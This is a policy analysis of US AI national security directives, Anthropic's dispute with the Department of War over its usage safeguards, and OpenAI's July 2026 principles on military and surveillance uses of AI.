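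### Did NSM-25 create dependence on one vendor?

The White House fact sheet announcing the new memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that NSM-25 "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies." In NSPM-11 itself, Trump made the accusation more loosely, against "previous administrations."

NSM-25's purchasing provisions should add vendors, since they call for helping inexperienced companies "meaningfully compete." The strongest support for the charge that the memorandum encouraged reliance on one supplier comes from Biden's instructions to put technical capability first and to share AI systems between agencies. If one model was clearly the best, agencies following both instructions might all have chosen it. But neither instruction told them to rely on one supplier, and there is no sign that either led them to choose Claude.

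The department did depend on Anthropic to some extent, since it had few other frontier models for classified work and gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. That dependence came more from accreditation and Anthropic's early start than from NSM-25. The department had also signed agreements with four developers in July 2025, while NSM-25 was in force, and Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors.

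It is fairer to say that NSM-25 failed to prevent the problem. Biden had only three months after signing it to carry out his purchasing plans, and Trump's officials then had more than sixteen months before replacing it. The department reached agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, a month before NSPM-11, so it didn't need a new presidential memorandum to find more suppliers.

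### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI published its own rules on July 8, the day Hegseth's 180 days ran out, though it didn't connect the two. OpenAI said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the rules covered its existing work with the Department of War. It had held listening sessions for employees and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give an independent opinion.

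OpenAI's principles rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. They also mark a shift from December 2024, when executives told worried employees that the work with Anduril was only for defensive systems. In the new document, OpenAI rejected a categorical line between offense and defense, because the same capability can serve either, and said it does not exclude offensive military operations.

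OpenAI's position on weapons is also more permissive than the February promise may suggest. Under that promise, the department could not use OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI won't support systems that choose and attack targets on their own "without appropriate levels of human authorization." But it doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions. It also allows uses related to targeting after closer review.

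OpenAI accepted one of the worries behind Anthropic's refusal. It wrote that existing legal and oversight frameworks may not anticipate every risk from AI, and that some may need to change before governments use it in certain ways. OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and wants elected institutions to make most of these decisions. Amodei had been unwilling to allow the disputed uses in the meantime.

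### Had safeguards been a condition of entry?

Anthropic made its defense work conditional on its own safeguards rather than the government's. Biden's AI Framework offered little on the subjects of the two limits Anthropic defended, so a belief that Biden had ruled out those uses could not have been its reason for entering defense work. Anthropic also refused the "any lawful use" clause while the Framework was still in force, so it was alarmed by the demand to give up its own terms.

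OpenAI praised the White House's framework in October 2024 for opening up more security work, but it did not slow down when Trump withdrew the framework. In the month before it published its principles, it set up cyber defense partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan and several European countries, among others. The principles mention neither NSM-25 nor NSPM-11. By 2026, at least, OpenAI was willing to work without Biden's limits, although by then it may have found security work hard to leave.

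Part of the department's oversight had lapsed well before June 2026. Bot Mutiny noted that Congress's auditors found the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that only three of ten positions for this work were filled in February 2026. The four large agreements of July 2025 came while the council was not meeting. Developers may not have known this, but a company that had made government safeguards a condition of its work would have had good reason to ask.

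### From partnership to pressure

In October 2024, Meta could keep its ban on military use and lose only possible sales. Anthropic faced far greater losses in 2026, after it had taken on defense work and refused to change its terms. It estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

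Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors to see. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat." Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Still, the pressure did not amount to forced recruitment. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and a developer that had never supplied the military would have had no contract for him to cancel.

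The government was under pressure too. Nguyen wrote that the security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the country cannot replicate the technology or easily stop using it. He saw NSPM-11 as an attempt to gain leverage over the companies that control the technology, through valuable contracts, penalties and a choice of several suppliers. He thought Congress should define unlawful domestic surveillance, since neither a company nor the executive branch should do so alone.

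Officials kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April 2026, the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.
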